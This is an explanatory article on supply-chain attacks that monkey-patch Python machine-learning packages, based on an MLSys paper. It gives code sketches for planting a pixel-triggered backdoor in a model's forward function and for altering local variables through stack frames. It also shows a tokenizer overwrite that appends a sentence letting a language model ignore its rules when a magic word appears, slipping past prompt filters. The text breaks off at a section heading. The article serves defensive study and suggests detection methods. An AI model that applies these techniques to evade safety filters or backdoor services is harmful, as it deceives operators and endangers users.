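# Supply-chain attacks that overwrite variables and functions in machine-learning packages

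## What is this kind of attack, and what must one know about Python packages to follow it?

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software that the victim chose to install. In one form that can affect machine-learning programs written in Python, an installed package changes how a model behaves by replacing another package's variables or functions while the program runs. The attack leaves the machine-learning framework's source code unchanged, and it need not modify any other file or open a network connection.

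Programmers call the replacement step monkey patching, or overwriting, and many use it for legitimate purposes, such as swapping a slow function for a fake one during a test. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) presented malicious monkey patching as a new class of attack on machine-learning models. The paper appeared at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems. Its argument depends on how Python programs load the code they need.

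### Packages, modules and imports

A developer might build a small web service that labels photographs. A customer uploads a picture and gets back a word such as "cat". The developer writes a few hundred lines of Python and relies on other people's packages for the rest. Pillow opens the image file, TorchVision resizes the picture, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, runs the model. The model consists of a large set of numbers fixed by training, called weights, and a function that uses them to turn a picture into a score for each possible label.

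All these libraries consist of modules. The Python documentation's *Modules* defines a module as "a file containing Python definitions and statements". The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* adds a second type, the extension module, which programmers write in a language such as C and ship as a compiled file.

A package is a collection of modules that a developer installs together. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* separates two senses of the word. A distribution package is what a developer installs, and an import package is what the code then loads. The two usually share a name, but a developer who installs `Pillow` writes `import PIL`, a name kept from the older library that Pillow grew out of. Any developer may publish on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the default public catalogue, which does not require the two names to match. Someone who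 sees `import foo` in a program and installs `foo` from PyPI may therefore get an unrelated or malicious package.

In Python, a global variable is a name defined at the top level of a module, outside any function. This includes functions and classes as well as numbers and settings, because defining a function assigns an object to a name, just as an ordinary assignment does. TorchVision's `resize`, for example, is a global variable whose value is a function. If other code assigns a different function to that name, any code that later looks up `resize` in that module gets the substitute.

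The Python documentation describes each module's set of names as private. This prevents accidental clashes when two modules both use a name such as `size`, but it doesn't prevent deliberate access. The same page explains that outside code can "touch a module's global variables" with the notation it uses to call the module's functions.

An import statement gives one module access to another. The first time a program imports a module, Python finds the file, runs the statements in it and stores the resulting module object in a table called `sys.modules`. On later imports, from anywhere in the program, Python checks that table first and returns the same object. For most packages, the code that runs on import is in a file named `__init__.py`. According to *The import system* in the Python documentation, this file can contain the same code as any other module. Importing a package therefore runs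 its author's code before the program calls any of the package's functions.

Python keeps only one copy of each module, and the Python documentation's *Programming FAQ* recommends using this as the standard way to share settings. One module holds a value, another changes it, and the main program then reads the changed value. PyTorch is shared in the same way. The photo service, TorchVision and any other package that imports PyTorch all use the same copy, so if one of them changes it, the change affects them all.

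### Direct and transitive dependencies

The photo service's developer lists three packages that the service requires: PyTorch, TorchVision and Pillow. These are its direct dependencies. PyTorch has its own requirements, including fsspec, which gives programs a common way to access different kinds of file storage, and networkx, which handles graphs. These are transitive dependencies of the photo service, meaning packages it installs only because another package needs them. They don't appear in the developer's code, and the developer may never have heard of them.

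The installer, pip, does this automatically. It reads the dependencies each package declares and selects versions. If those versions are incompatible, it goes back and tries others, as the pip documentation's *Dependency Resolution* explains. Unless the developer has fixed the versions in advance, pip selects which release of fsspec is installed on the server.

Installing even a small package can install others that it depends on. Pozo Ramos, in *transitive dependency*, shows that installing requests, a popular package for fetching web pages, installs four others. Gao and colleagues count 14 for requests, including those its developers use to work on it, and 305 for Hugging Face's transformers, a package for running language models and similar systems. The 305 may also include development tools, in which case a service that only uses transformers would load far fewer packages, though still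 many that its developer did not choose.

An installed package's code ordinarily runs only when a program imports the package. Some packages import a dependency only when a program uses a particular feature, and a compromised fsspec would usually have no effect on a service that never imports it. The exception is a startup hook, a file or setting that makes Python run a package's code whenever the interpreter starts, even if nothing imports the package.

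### One process, and no permissions inside it

When the photo service starts, the operating system creates a process for it, which is a running program with its own memory. The operating system keeps this memory separate from that of other processes and controls which files and connections the process may use. These permissions apply to the process as a whole, so the operating system does not distinguish between PyTorch, Pillow, fsspec and the developer's own few hundred lines of code, which all run inside it.

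A phone asks its owner before an app may use the camera, but a Python package does not need permission to access another package's variables. According to Python Security, a security guide for the language, Python has no internal separation of privileges, so an attacker who can run arbitrary Python code has more or less full access. The guide recommends running all of Python inside a sandbox, which limits what a process can reach, rather than trying to build a sandbox within Python. This only partly helps against the attack described here. A sandbox can keep the photo service from reaching the server's password file, but it cannot keep fsspec from reaching the model, because both are in the same sandbox.

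Gao and colleagues distinguish two degrees of exposure. Importing a package gives it access to global variables throughout the program. Calling one of its functions also lets that function look back through the stack frames (the records of function calls still in progress) and alter local variables that the caller never passed to it. In the photo service, these could include the picture a customer has just uploaded.

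The paper's introduction attributes such attacks to "poorly-documented features of Python". That describes one of its techniques for changing local variables, which uses an undocumented function of the interpreter, but not the overwriting of global variables, which Python's tutorial and FAQ both describe. Python's maintainers judge security reports against stated threat models, and the Python Developer's Guide's *Security policy* warns that "not all bugs are vulnerabilities". The manual recommends overwriting global variables as a way to share settings, so it is hardly even a bug, and defenders are unlikely to get a patch that removes it.

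### How the attack differs from an ordinary supply-chain attack

Most research on supply-chain attacks is about how hostile code gets into a package. Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks*, catalogued 117 ways of doing this, in three groups. An attacker can publish a new malicious package and advertise it, give a package a name that people will confuse with a real one (`dajngo` for `django`), or subvert a legitimate package. The third group is the largest, and includes submitting a harmless-looking change that the maintainers accept and taking over a maintainer's account. Ladisa and colleagues deliberately leave out what the code does once it is in place.

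The MLSys paper is about what the malicious code does once it is in place. Overwriting still depends on one of the familiar ways in, and Gao and colleagues change only the target. An ordinary attack uses the package to reach the machine and steal whatever is valuable on it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes an example that affected PyTorch users in late 2022. Someone uploaded to PyPI a malicious package called `torchtriton`, the name of a genuine PyTorch dependency, and some installations picked up the malicious one. It collected usernames, environment variables, the system's password file and contents of the user's home directory, and sent them out. The victims were machine-learning developers, but the attack would have worked much the same way on anyone else. It also had to read sensitive files and contact an outside server, and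 a monitoring tool can notice both.

With overwriting, the target is the model, and the harm falls under the three headings that security engineers use for any asset:

- Integrity: the photo service gives a wrong label, perhaps only when a picture contains a secret pattern.
- Confidentiality: the weights, which may have cost a great deal to train, leak out.
- Availability: the model stops giving useful answers.

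Gao and colleagues name integrity, confidentiality and availability as targets, but none of their examples is mainly an attack on availability. The examples cover attacks on integrity and confidentiality, and ways to switch off a model's defences.

Tampering with the model file itself is a related problem with a different remedy. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes that publishers sign their models so that users can detect a substitute. Such a signature would still be valid after an overwrite, because the overwrite changes the code that uses the model and leaves the signed weights intact.

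### The threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do and know, and what defenses are already in place. In the MLSys paper, Gao and colleagues assume an unusually well-prepared defender, a service whose operators know about both ordinary supply-chain attacks and common attacks on models. The operators look for unexpected network traffic and suspicious system calls, which are requests that a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. They also watch for customers who send many inputs close to the border between two labels, a known method of copying a model from the outside.

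The attacker can contribute code to one open-source package that the service depends on, directly or transitively. The attacker knows which framework and dependencies the service uses, and avoids sensitive system calls and unusual traffic. The package's maintainers review contributions, but the paper does not assume they have a strong background in security.

How much the attacker must know depends on what they want to overwrite. PyTorch's code is public, so anyone who knows that a service uses PyTorch can look up the functions it is likely to call. The service's own code may be private, and to alter a particular local variable in it, the attacker would have to know or guess the names used there.

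According to the paper, an attacker can benefit without opening a new connection to the outside because the service already has one. The attacker can send a photograph like any other customer, and an overwritten function can react to a pattern in it or hide information in the reply. This requires access to the service, so an internal system that only trusted staff can query would be harder to exploit in this way, although a change that makes the model worse for everybody needs no such access.

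In the threat model, operators watch what the program does while it runs, but the paper does not assume that anyone has read the source code of every dependency to look for overwrites. Gao and colleagues recommend this check as a safeguard.

### What the MLSys paper contributes

The paper explains the mechanism, uses short code sketches to apply it to models and their defences, and surveys how often developers of popular projects discuss supply-chain security. Its claimed novelty is that it combines the security of software packages with the weaknesses of models, which researchers had mostly studied separately. Later papers also examine the threat. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) cites the paper as prior work and describes an attacker who republishes an unaltered model with a modified wrapper, the code around the model that handles its inputs and outputs. *(A)iSpy*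 (2026) considers a malicious extension that registers itself with the software that runs a model through an interface intended for add-ons, whereas an overwrite requires only an import.

The paper reports no success rates for its attacks. Gao and colleagues did not measure how often a backdoor in a working service would respond to its trigger, submit their sketches to maintainers, or test them against a named scanner. These omissions matter little for the mechanism, which follows from documented behaviour of Python and which anyone can confirm in a few lines of code. They matter more for the claim that "a few simple Python tricks could already bypass all existing safeguards". The paper supports this claim by arguing that the usual tools look for system calls and network access, and that the sketches contain neither. This argument is reasonable for tools that look only for those signs, but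 it does not establish that a reviewer, or a tool that looks for other things, would miss the attacks.

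## How does one package change a variable or function inside another?

Gao and colleagues illustrate an overwrite with a harmless example that sets PyTorch's value of π to 3.0. In the two-file version below, which has shorter names, `helper` is the compromised dependency and `main.py` is the program that uses it.

```python
# helper/__init__.py
try:
    import torch
    torch.pi = 3.0
except ImportError:
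    pass
```

```python
# main.py
import helper
import torch
print(torch.pi)      # 3.0
```

PyTorch provides `torch.pi` as a convenience for writing formulas. Its compiled routines, such as the one that calculates sines, do not look up `torch.pi`, so changing it affects only Python code that reads it. An attacker would choose a more useful target, but the steps would be the same.

### From the import to the altered value

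When `main.py` reaches `import helper`, Python finds no entry for `helper` in `sys.modules`, the table of loaded modules. So it creates an empty module object, adds it to the table and runs the code in `helper/__init__.py`.

That code begins by importing PyTorch, so Python repeats the same steps. PyTorch's start-up code fills the new module object with names, including `pi`. According to the Python documentation, an import statement searches for the module, then binds the result to a name in the importing code. The name `torch` inside `helper` therefore belongs only to `helper`, but it refers to an object that the whole process shares.

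The next statement is `torch.pi = 3.0`. A Python module object keeps its global variables in a dictionary, a table that maps names to values, and the assignment replaces the value stored under `pi`. PyTorch's file on disk still contains the correct definition.

`main.py` then runs its own `import torch` and gets the same object from `sys.modules`. Python does not run PyTorch's start-up code again, so the changed value remains and the program prints 3.0.

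A program can call `importlib.reload` to run a module's code again inside the existing module object, which would restore `pi` until some package overwrote it again. Ordinary programs have little reason to do this, and a large framework with compiled parts may not work correctly if it is started twice in one process.

Deleting PyTorch's entry from `sys.modules` is a worse remedy, because the next import creates a second module object while every package that imported PyTorch earlier keeps the first. The photo service could then have a clean copy while TorchVision still used the altered one.

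Any package can also replace a whole module by assigning a different object to that module's name in `sys.modules`. Later imports of that name then return the substitute. The π example replaces only a single variable.

### What the try/except wrapper does

In Python, `try` marks code that may fail, and `except` marks the code to run if it fails in a particular way. If PyTorch is missing, `import torch` raises an `ImportError`, and the `pass` statement does nothing, so the program continues. Gao and colleagues include this wrapper because the attacker cannot know which of the package's users have PyTorch.

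The wrapper also makes the change harder to notice. The maintainers of a small file-handling package may well run their automated tests on a machine without PyTorch. The wrapper lets those tests pass without running the line that changes π. Otherwise, they would stop immediately with an error naming `torch`. The wrapper doesn't look odd either, because many legitimate packages use one to support optional features.

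However, it hides nothing from a person who reads the file, and it doesn't hide the time and memory needed to load PyTorch. If PyTorch is installed, importing `helper` loads it even when the program doesn't use it, and a developer may wonder why a small utility now starts slowly and uses a lot of memory.

Gao and colleagues say the technique must not create a circular dependency, where two modules import each other. If it does, the target package may overwrite the change as it finishes loading. Python adds a module to `sys.modules` before running its code, because otherwise two such modules could keep loading each other forever. Suppose PyTorch imports `helper` halfway through start-up. When `helper` then imports PyTorch, it gets the partly loaded module. `helper` can set `pi` there, but if PyTorch has not yet run the line that defines `pi`, that line will overwrite the new value.

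An attacker's code might try to wrap a PyTorch function before PyTorch has defined it. This causes an `AttributeError`, which the wrapper above does not catch, so the failure would be visible. A dependency that PyTorch loads later, when a program uses a particular feature, does not have this problem.

### Does the order of imports matter?

According to Gao and colleagues, once the program has imported the compromised package, later references to `torch.pi` get the new value "regardless of the importing order". This is true of their example. If `main.py` imports PyTorch first and `helper` second, `torch.pi` starts with the correct value, but `helper` then changes it in the shared module object, and the program prints 3.0.

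The claim does not hold for code that has made its own copy of the value:

```python
from torch import pi
import helper
import torch
print(pi)            # 3.14159...
print(torch.pi)      # 3.0
```

The statement `from torch import pi` creates a new variable in `main.py` and gives it the current value of `torch.pi`. When `helper` later changes the `pi` entry in PyTorch's dictionary, the variable in `main.py` keeps the old value. PyTorch imports its own `pi` from Python's standard `math` module in the same way, so overwriting `math.pi` after PyTorch has loaded does not change `torch.pi`.

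The reverse order has a lasting effect too. A program that runs `from torch import pi` after the overwrite copies 3.0, and keeps it even if someone later repairs `torch.pi`. The outcome depends on when the program reads the value:

| What the program does | If the overwrite came earlier | If the overwrite comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Reads `torch.pi` afresh at each use | 3.0 | 3.0 from the next use onwards |
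| Runs `from torch import pi` once | 3.0 | 3.14159… |
| Calculates `2 * torch.pi` once and stores the result | 6.0 | 6.28318… |
| Defines a function with `pi=torch.pi` as a default setting | 3.0 | 3.14159… |

Copying a function early protects less than copying a number early. Suppose the photo service imports TorchVision's `resize` by name before `helper` runs. The service keeps the original function, but each time a Python function runs, it looks up global names in the module where it was defined. If `helper` has replaced another function that `resize` calls, the original `resize` will call the replacement.

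Importing names early is therefore a weak defence. The same rule also makes attacks harder, because changing one name may not affect every part of a program that uses the function.

### Replacing a method reaches objects that already exist

A class is a template for objects, and its methods are the functions that all those objects share. The model in the photo service is one such object. Its designer derives a more specific class from PyTorch's general `Module` class, and the service creates the model from that class when it starts.

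Overwriting a method affects objects that the program created earlier, as a toy example shows:

```python
class Greeter:
    def greet(self):
        return "hello"

g = Greeter()
Greeter.greet = lambda self: "goodbye"
print(g.greet())     # goodbye
```

The object `g` existed before the change, but it never had its own copy of `greet`. At each call, Python looks for the method in the object, then in its class, and then in the classes from which that class derives. It finds whatever is there at the time. (`lambda` is a short way of writing a function.)

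Importing the class by name would not protect the program from this overwrite. `from some_module import Greeter` gives the program its own name for the same class object that other code uses, and the overwrite changes that object. Overwriting `torch.pi` only makes that name refer to a different number, so code that saved the old number earlier still has it.

Methods are an attractive target in a service that loads its model once and then runs for weeks, because replacing a method can change a model that is already loaded. Gao and colleagues describe intercepting a vision model's `forward` function, the method that turns an input into an output. Such a change would apply from the next request.

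Two details of method lookup limit the technique. If a specific class defines its own `forward`, as nearly every model does, Python finds that version first, so replacing `forward` on the general `Module` class doesn't affect that class. The attacker has to change the specific class or something else that every call passes through. A program that stored the method itself in a variable before the change, as in `f = g.greet`, also keeps using the old function.

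Some types do not allow assignment. A line like `str.upper = ...` or `list.append = ...` raises an error because Python marks its built-in types, such as those for text, lists and numbers, as immutable. Assigning to a method of NumPy's array type also raises an error. Code can add new methods to PyTorch's `Tensor`, the class for the arrays of numbers that models work on, because PyTorch defines it in Python on top of a compiled type. Python's enumerations, which developers use for fixed sets of named options, do not allow code to reassign an existing option.

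Python doesn't let packages modify its built-in types, but it doesn't protect the names programs use to find them. Those names are stored in a module called `builtins`, along with functions such as `len`, which counts the items in a list. According to the Python documentation, there is only one type of module object, whether the module is written in Python or C. Any package can therefore replace `len` in `builtins`, just as it can replace `pi` in PyTorch. Compiled code can also bypass the interpreter's check on types because it runs in the same memory.

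### Changing the local variables of a function that is still running

The techniques described so far can't reach a function's local variables, because these belong to one call and disappear when it ends. But if the function calls into a compromised package, the package can access them through the stack frames. Gao and colleagues show this with a list, and the example below works the same way.

```python
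import inspect

def log_event():
    caller = inspect.currentframe().f_back
    caller.f_locals["labels"].append("dog")

def classify():
    labels = ["cat"]
    log_event()
    return labels    # ["cat", "dog"]
```

Here `log_event` belongs to the compromised package and `classify` to the photo service. `inspect` is a standard module for examining running code. Its `currentframe` function returns the running function's frame, `f_back` gives the caller's frame, and `f_locals` gives access to the caller's variables by name. `log_event` can therefore reach `labels` even though the service never passed `labels` to it. By following `f_back` repeatedly, the package could reach every function in the current chain of calls.

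A list is mutable, which means its contents can change while it remains the same object. `log_event` gets the same list that the caller is using and adds an item to it, so it doesn't need to assign anything to the caller's variable. This works in both old and new versions of Python.

Numbers, strings and tuples (fixed sequences of values) are immutable. To turn a caller's `"cat"` into `"dog"`, the package has to point the caller's variable at a different string, and until recently that was awkward. For speed, Python keeps a function's local variables in an array. Up to version 3.12, `f_locals` returned a dictionary that Python had copied from this array, so writing to it changed only the copy. Shannon and Gao (2021), in *PEP 667*, a formal proposal to change the language, illustrate the problem with two nearly identical pieces of code that set `x` to 1 and then use `f_locals` to set it to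 2. In the body of a class, the code prints 2. In a function, it prints 1. (This is Tian Gao, a different person from Yue Gao of the MLSys paper.)

The MLSys paper gets around this with `PyFrame_LocalsToFast`, an interpreter function that copied the dictionary back into the array. Python code cannot normally call it, so the example uses `ctypes`, a standard module for calling compiled functions. Shannon and Gao describe this method as unreliable. The function wrote back every variable in the dictionary, which undid any changes the program had made to those variables since Python made the copy. This could have caused unrelated errors in the victim's program and drawn attention to the attack.

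Python 3.13, released on 7 October 2024, adopted the proposal. In a function, `f_locals` now returns a write-through proxy, an object that behaves much like a dictionary but reads and writes the function's actual variables. A plain assignment is therefore enough:

```python
def change_label():
    caller = inspect.currentframe().f_back
    caller.f_locals["label"] = "dog"

def classify():
    label = "cat"
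    change_label()
    return label     # "cat" up to Python 3.12, "dog" from 3.13
```

According to the Python (2024) release notes, the change was made for debuggers, which let a developer pause a program and alter its variables. The old behaviour made these tools unreliable too.

The call in the MLSys paper, `PyFrame_LocalsToFast`, "now does nothing", according to *Frame objects*, a Python reference page for C programmers. *PEP 667* originally scheduled the function for removal in Python 3.15, but the removal was dropped after a participant in the proposal's public discussion asked whether there was a special reason for it and was told there was none.

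The paper's Python example still works on newer versions of Python, though for a different reason. It first updates `f_locals`, which now changes the variable immediately, and then makes a call that does nothing. The paper's C version, as printed, should fail with an error on Python 3.13, because it writes the new value with a function that accepts only real dictionaries, and Python 3.13 supplies a proxy instead.

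Through the proxy, a package can give an existing variable a new value but cannot delete it. It can add a new name, but the running function will not treat that name as one of its variables. The package can make these changes only while the target function is still running. Calling the built-in function `locals()` inside a function returns an independent copy, so changing that copy does not change the function's variables.

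The main consequence for defenders is that a package can now change a caller's string or number without an obscure call into the interpreter. Searching for `PyFrame_LocalsToFast` will find code modelled on the paper, but on current Python versions the more general sign of an attack is a package that writes to `f_locals` and isn't a debugger or similar tool.

### Why compiled code is harder to read

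Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the same changes from an extension module written in C, and can withhold the C source. The effect on PyTorch is identical because compiled code can use the interpreter's public functions to import a module and assign to one of its names, which alters the same dictionary entry.

In Python, a reviewer can find `torch.pi = 3.0` with a text search and read what it does. The equivalent C code is harder to review once compiled, because it becomes machine instructions that load addresses and numbers and jump to other functions. An analyst can use a disassembler to turn these into a readable listing, but still has to work out which functions the code calls and with what values. The words `torch` and `pi` may survive as text in the compiled file, but they don't show what the code does with them.

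PyTorch, NumPy and Pillow all contain compiled files, mostly for speed, so a compiled file is not suspicious in itself. If a package publishes its C source, a reviewer can read that instead, but must also confirm that the compiled file was built from it.

### Overwriting files on disk

An overwrite in memory lasts only as long as the process. When the photo service restarts, Python loads PyTorch from its unaltered files, and π is correct again until `helper` next runs. A package can also replace another package's code on disk, and that change survives a restart. Packages regularly do this by accident.

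Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ModuleGuard*, studied how Python packages accidentally overwrite each other's files. By default, pip installs all packages into one folder, `site-packages`, without separating them. If two packages contain a module with the same path, the one installed later overwrites the other's file. Java's packaging system avoids this by giving each package and version its own path, and Rust's by using separate folders.

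One example is a project called ysr-monitor, which depends on two packages that each contain a file named `board.py`. Only one of the two files remains after installation. Another example involves Albumentations, a package that alters images to make training data more varied. It required one edition of the OpenCV image library directly and received another through a dependency, and both editions install a module called `cv2`. OpenCV's documentation warns users not to install the two together, but a developer who doesn't know about the indirect dependency has no reason to look for the warning.

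Zhu and colleagues collected 97 reports of conflicting module names from GitHub and Stack Overflow. Of these conflicts, 64 were between unrelated packages, 21 were with Python's standard library, and 12 were within the dependencies of a single project. They then examined the latest versions of 424,408 projects on PyPI and found that 91,134 (21.45%) contained a module whose path clashed with one in another package.

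That percentage overstates the practical danger, because the packages clash only if somebody installs them together. Many clashes also come from files that a running program never uses, such as leftover folders of tests and examples. Of the 3,711 popular GitHub projects the researchers checked, 108 had a conflict among their dependencies at some point in their history, which gives a better idea of how often real software runs into trouble.

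Python's standard library is safe from this kind of accident because its files are in a different folder. A third-party package can still contain a module with the same name as a standard one. The program then gets the copy already in `sys.modules` or, if there isn't one, the first copy Python finds.

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes an attack that exploits such a clash. Many PyTorch models are stored in pickle, a file format that can name Python classes and functions for the loader to import and use. Because this is dangerous, PyTorch's default loader accepts only names on an approved list. One of them is `OrderedDict`, a kind of dictionary from the standard module `collections`. In one variant of the attack, the victim installs a package that supplies an altered `collections`, then loads a model file that refers to `OrderedDict`. The loader accepts the name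 because it is on the list, but uses the attacker's version of the code.

In this attack, the altered module is a new file on disk, and it takes effect because the in-memory `sys.modules` entry for `collections` points to that file instead of the genuine one. Pradhan and colleagues propose a defence in which the loader stops if a standard module was loaded from a folder for third-party packages. In their test, PyTorch's unmodified loader flagged 39 of 1,000 malicious files of this type. With the added check, it flagged all 1,000, and false alarms stayed at 54 among 3,000 harmless models.

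A more familiar defence is to check file hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so changing the file changes its hash. Packages in Python's standard installation format include a list of their files' hashes. If two packages both install `board.py`, the file on disk no longer matches the hash in the first package's list, so a hash check can catch the collision.

A check detects the attack in *ShadowPickle* only if it finds the `collections` file that Python loaded and compares it with the genuine version. The genuine file may be untouched, and the substitute may match the list that came with the malicious package.

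Python can also check a hash of a module's source file, but only to decide whether its cached copy of the module is current. To save time, Python stores a translated form of each module on disk, and it checks whether the source file has changed before using that copy. It normally compares the file's size and modification time, but it can compare a hash instead. Both checks happen before the module's code runs, so later assignments don't affect them.

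None of these checks detects the change to `torch.pi`. PyTorch's files are intact and in the right folder. The file that makes the change, `helper/__init__.py`, also matches its listed fingerprint, because the malicious line was already there when the attacker published the package.

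## What can an overwrite do to a model in use?

Changing `torch.pi` does little harm, because models seldom read it. Gao and colleagues apply the same technique to code that a working model does depend on. Their targets are the function that runs the model, the code that prepares text for a language model, the code that shrinks pictures, a function that a defence against model theft relies on, and the output that customers receive. All five attacks take place at inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests, and all five leave the weights unchanged. (Compromised code can also interfere with training, or with the random numbers that some models use.)

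The paper gives Python sketches for four of these attacks and describes the fifth in words. Most of the sketches would fail if pasted into a real program. The attacks could still work, but this suggests that they take more work than the short sketches show. An attacker would have to fit the code to the service's libraries and settings, and a mistake would often produce an error message the operators could see.

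### A backdoor in the forward function

In the photo service, the model's `forward` function turns an array of pixel values into a score for each label. Gao and colleagues use an overwrite to give this function a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. The attacker keeps the original function under another name and puts a replacement in its place. The replacement passes on the original's answer for almost every input, and gives the attacker's answer when the input contains the trigger. The same pattern works on Python's square-root function:

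```python
import math
original_sqrt = math.sqrt

def new_sqrt(x):
    if x == 1234:
        return 1.0
    return original_sqrt(x)

math.sqrt = new_sqrt
print(math.sqrt(9))       # 3.0
print(math.sqrt(1234))    # 1.0
```

A tester who tries ordinary numbers gets correct answers and has no reason to try 1234.

In the paper's version, the trigger is a few pixels with particular values. Earlier backdoors in image models usually relied on tampering with the training data so that the weights associate a pattern with a label. Gao and colleagues say such a trigger has to be a visible pattern or a distribution of noise. An overwritten `forward` can use just a few pixels because it checks them with an ordinary `if` statement. If pixel values were random, four chosen values between 0 and 255 would occur together by chance about once in 4.3 billion pictures. Real pixels are not random, but an attacker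 can choose an unlikely combination, so searching for the trigger by trying pictures is hopeless.

For any picture without the trigger, the model's output is exactly the same as before the overwrite, so its accuracy on a standard test doesn't change.

The printed sketch would not work. It lists five pixel positions but only four values, so the two lists cannot match. It also applies the positions directly to the input, which for PyTorch image models is normally a batch of pictures, ordered by picture, then colour channel, then height and width. Items 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 of such an array are whole pictures, not pixels, and a service that handles one picture at a time would get an error on every request. When the trigger is present, the sketch returns the number 1, but the service's code needs a score for every label.

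Even with these errors fixed, the sketch would probably look for the wrong pixel values. It looks for values such as 13 and 17, which come from the picture as the customer uploaded it. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.functional*, the function that usually converts a picture for the model divides each value by 255, so 13 becomes about 0.051. Many services then rescale the values again, and most of them shrink the picture before converting it, which can blend neighbouring pixels. An attacker who knows these steps can allow for them, so a replacement function could still inspect the input and change the answer.

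Other obstacles depend on how the service runs its model. An attacker can easily replace `forward` on the class the service uses if it is one of TorchVision's public designs, but this is harder if the class exists only in the company's private code. Some services also convert a finished model into a form that runs without Python. The converted model doesn't call the Python `forward` function, so overwriting that function after the conversion has no effect on requests to the model.

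### Text added at the tokenizer

Language models work with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits text into short pieces, or tokens, and gives each one a number. Many services check a customer's message for forbidden requests before passing it to the tokenizer, and Gao and colleagues add their text after that check.

The replacement tokenizer appends a sentence to whatever text it receives and then calls the original tokenizer. The added sentence permits the model to ignore its earlier rules if the user mentions a magic word. An attacker who knows the word can include it in a message to try to jailbreak the model, that is, to get answers that the developers meant to prevent.

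The overwrite changes only the tokens, so the customer's message and any log that the service writes before calling the tokenizer stay the same. A check on the incoming message can work correctly and still miss the attack, because it runs before the tokenizer does. A check on the model's replies could still catch a forbidden answer, because it runs on the real reply.

Gao and colleagues recommend that defenders also examine inputs in the embedding space, where a model represents its tokens as lists of numbers. Operators could first try a simpler check, turning the tokens back into text just before the model runs and comparing the result with the text they meant to send. An attacker could overwrite that conversion too, but would then have to tamper with a second function. The added sentence is 17 words long, so every request uses more tokens than its text should need. This might noticeably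 raise a service's running costs, particularly if most of its requests are short.

This attack is less reliable than the backdoor in `forward`. An `if` statement works the same way every time, but a language model may not follow an instruction to ignore its rules, and developers train models to resist such instructions.

The result may also depend on where the extra sentence ends up. Chat services format a conversation with a template that marks who is speaking and usually ends with the marker that opens the model's reply. If the service passes the whole formatted conversation through the tokenizer at once, the extra sentence comes after that marker and looks like the start of the model's own reply. It is hard to predict what a given model would do with it.

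The sketch should work when the tokenizer receives a single piece of text. Tokenizers often also accept a list of texts, and in Python, using `+=` to add a string to a list adds each character as a separate item. A batch of prompts would therefore gain about a hundred extra one-character prompts. An attacker could fix this in a line or two, but might not notice the problem if they had tested only single prompts.

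Some services use a separate safety filter to check each prompt. Gao and colleagues point out that a compromised package could interfere with the requests sent to the filter so that it never checks the real prompt.

### A weaker way of shrinking pictures

An image model usually needs pictures of a fixed size, so the photo service shrinks each upload before running the model. Suppose it shrinks a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 256 by 256. Each pixel in the small picture then stands for a 4-by-4 block of 16 pixels in the large one. Shrinking methods differ in how many of those 16 pixels they use.

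The nearest-neighbour method copies one pixel from each block of 16 and ignores the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels it copies can control the entire shrunken picture by altering only those, 65,536 out of 1,048,576. A person viewing the upload might see a cat with some speckling, while the model receives a picture of a dog. Researchers call this an image-scaling attack. It gets easier the more the picture is shrunk, because a tenfold reduction on each side keeps only 1 pixel in 100.

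Area averaging takes the mean of all 16 pixels. If an attacker changes one pixel in a black block from 0 to 255 (white), the mean rises only to about 16, so the block's pixel in the small picture is still nearly black. To make that pixel white, the attacker has to whiten the entire block, which would be obvious to anyone who looked at the upload.

Bilinear interpolation, another common method, lies between the two. In its plain form, it blends 4 of the 16 pixels at this reduction, and Gao and colleagues classify it as vulnerable.

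A service that uses area averaging is not open to the attack, so the paper proposes an overwrite that makes it so. After importing TorchVision's module of image functions as `F`, the compromised package runs one line:

```python
F.InterpolationMode.AREA = F.InterpolationMode.NEAREST
```

The overwrite is meant to make the service use nearest neighbour while its code still specifies area averaging. A reviewer who read only that code would see the safe method named there.

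In current versions of TorchVision, this line has no effect on a working service. PyTorch's source code lists seven options in the `InterpolationMode` enumeration (nearest, nearest-exact, bilinear, bicubic, box, hamming and lanczos), and `AREA` is not one of them. Python allows code to add a new name to an enumeration, so the line runs without an error, but no working service can depend on `AREA` because using it would have failed before the overwrite. PyTorch provides area averaging through a separate function, `interpolate`. pub.dev's *InterpolationMode enum*, which documents a third-party package with a similar list of options, describes that package's area method as equivalent to `interpolate`.

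The closest option in the list is `BOX`, which averages whole blocks. TorchVision includes it for compatibility with Pillow. Python would not let an attacker redirect `BOX` in the same way, because it is an existing option. Similarly, Python's *Enum HOWTO* says that code defining an enumeration is "not allowed" to give an attribute the name of an existing option.

These rules protect against accidents more than against attackers. Ethan Furman, who worked on Python's enumerations, wrote in a 2013 discussion on Python's bug tracker that they are "supposed to be constant" but that almost everything in Python can be changed.

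The attack is still possible because an attacker has other targets. A package can replace TorchVision's `resize`, an ordinary function, with one that ignores the resizing method the service specifies. It can also alter the ordinary dictionary that TorchVision uses to translate its options into Pillow's numeric codes, since dictionaries lack the protection that enumerations have.

The attacker's gain depends on the resizing method the service already uses. By default, `resize` uses bilinear interpolation with antialiasing, which blends a wider area than plain bilinear interpolation, so fewer input pixels have no effect on the output. For tensors, this became the default only in version 0.17. Earlier versions used plain bilinear interpolation by default, so an attacker could have tried an image-scaling attack on a service that shrank tensors with the default settings, without compromising any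 package.

The change affects every customer's pictures, so the operators have a chance to notice it. According to an older page of PyTorch's documentation, Pillow images and tensors come out slightly different when shrunk, and this can significantly change how well a network performs. Nearest neighbour and area averaging differ by more than that. Operators who regularly test the model on labelled pictures might see a drop in accuracy, provided the test uses the same shrinking code as the live service. Comparing a few shrunken pictures with copies saved earlier would be a more sensitive test.

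### A softmax that misleads a defence against model theft

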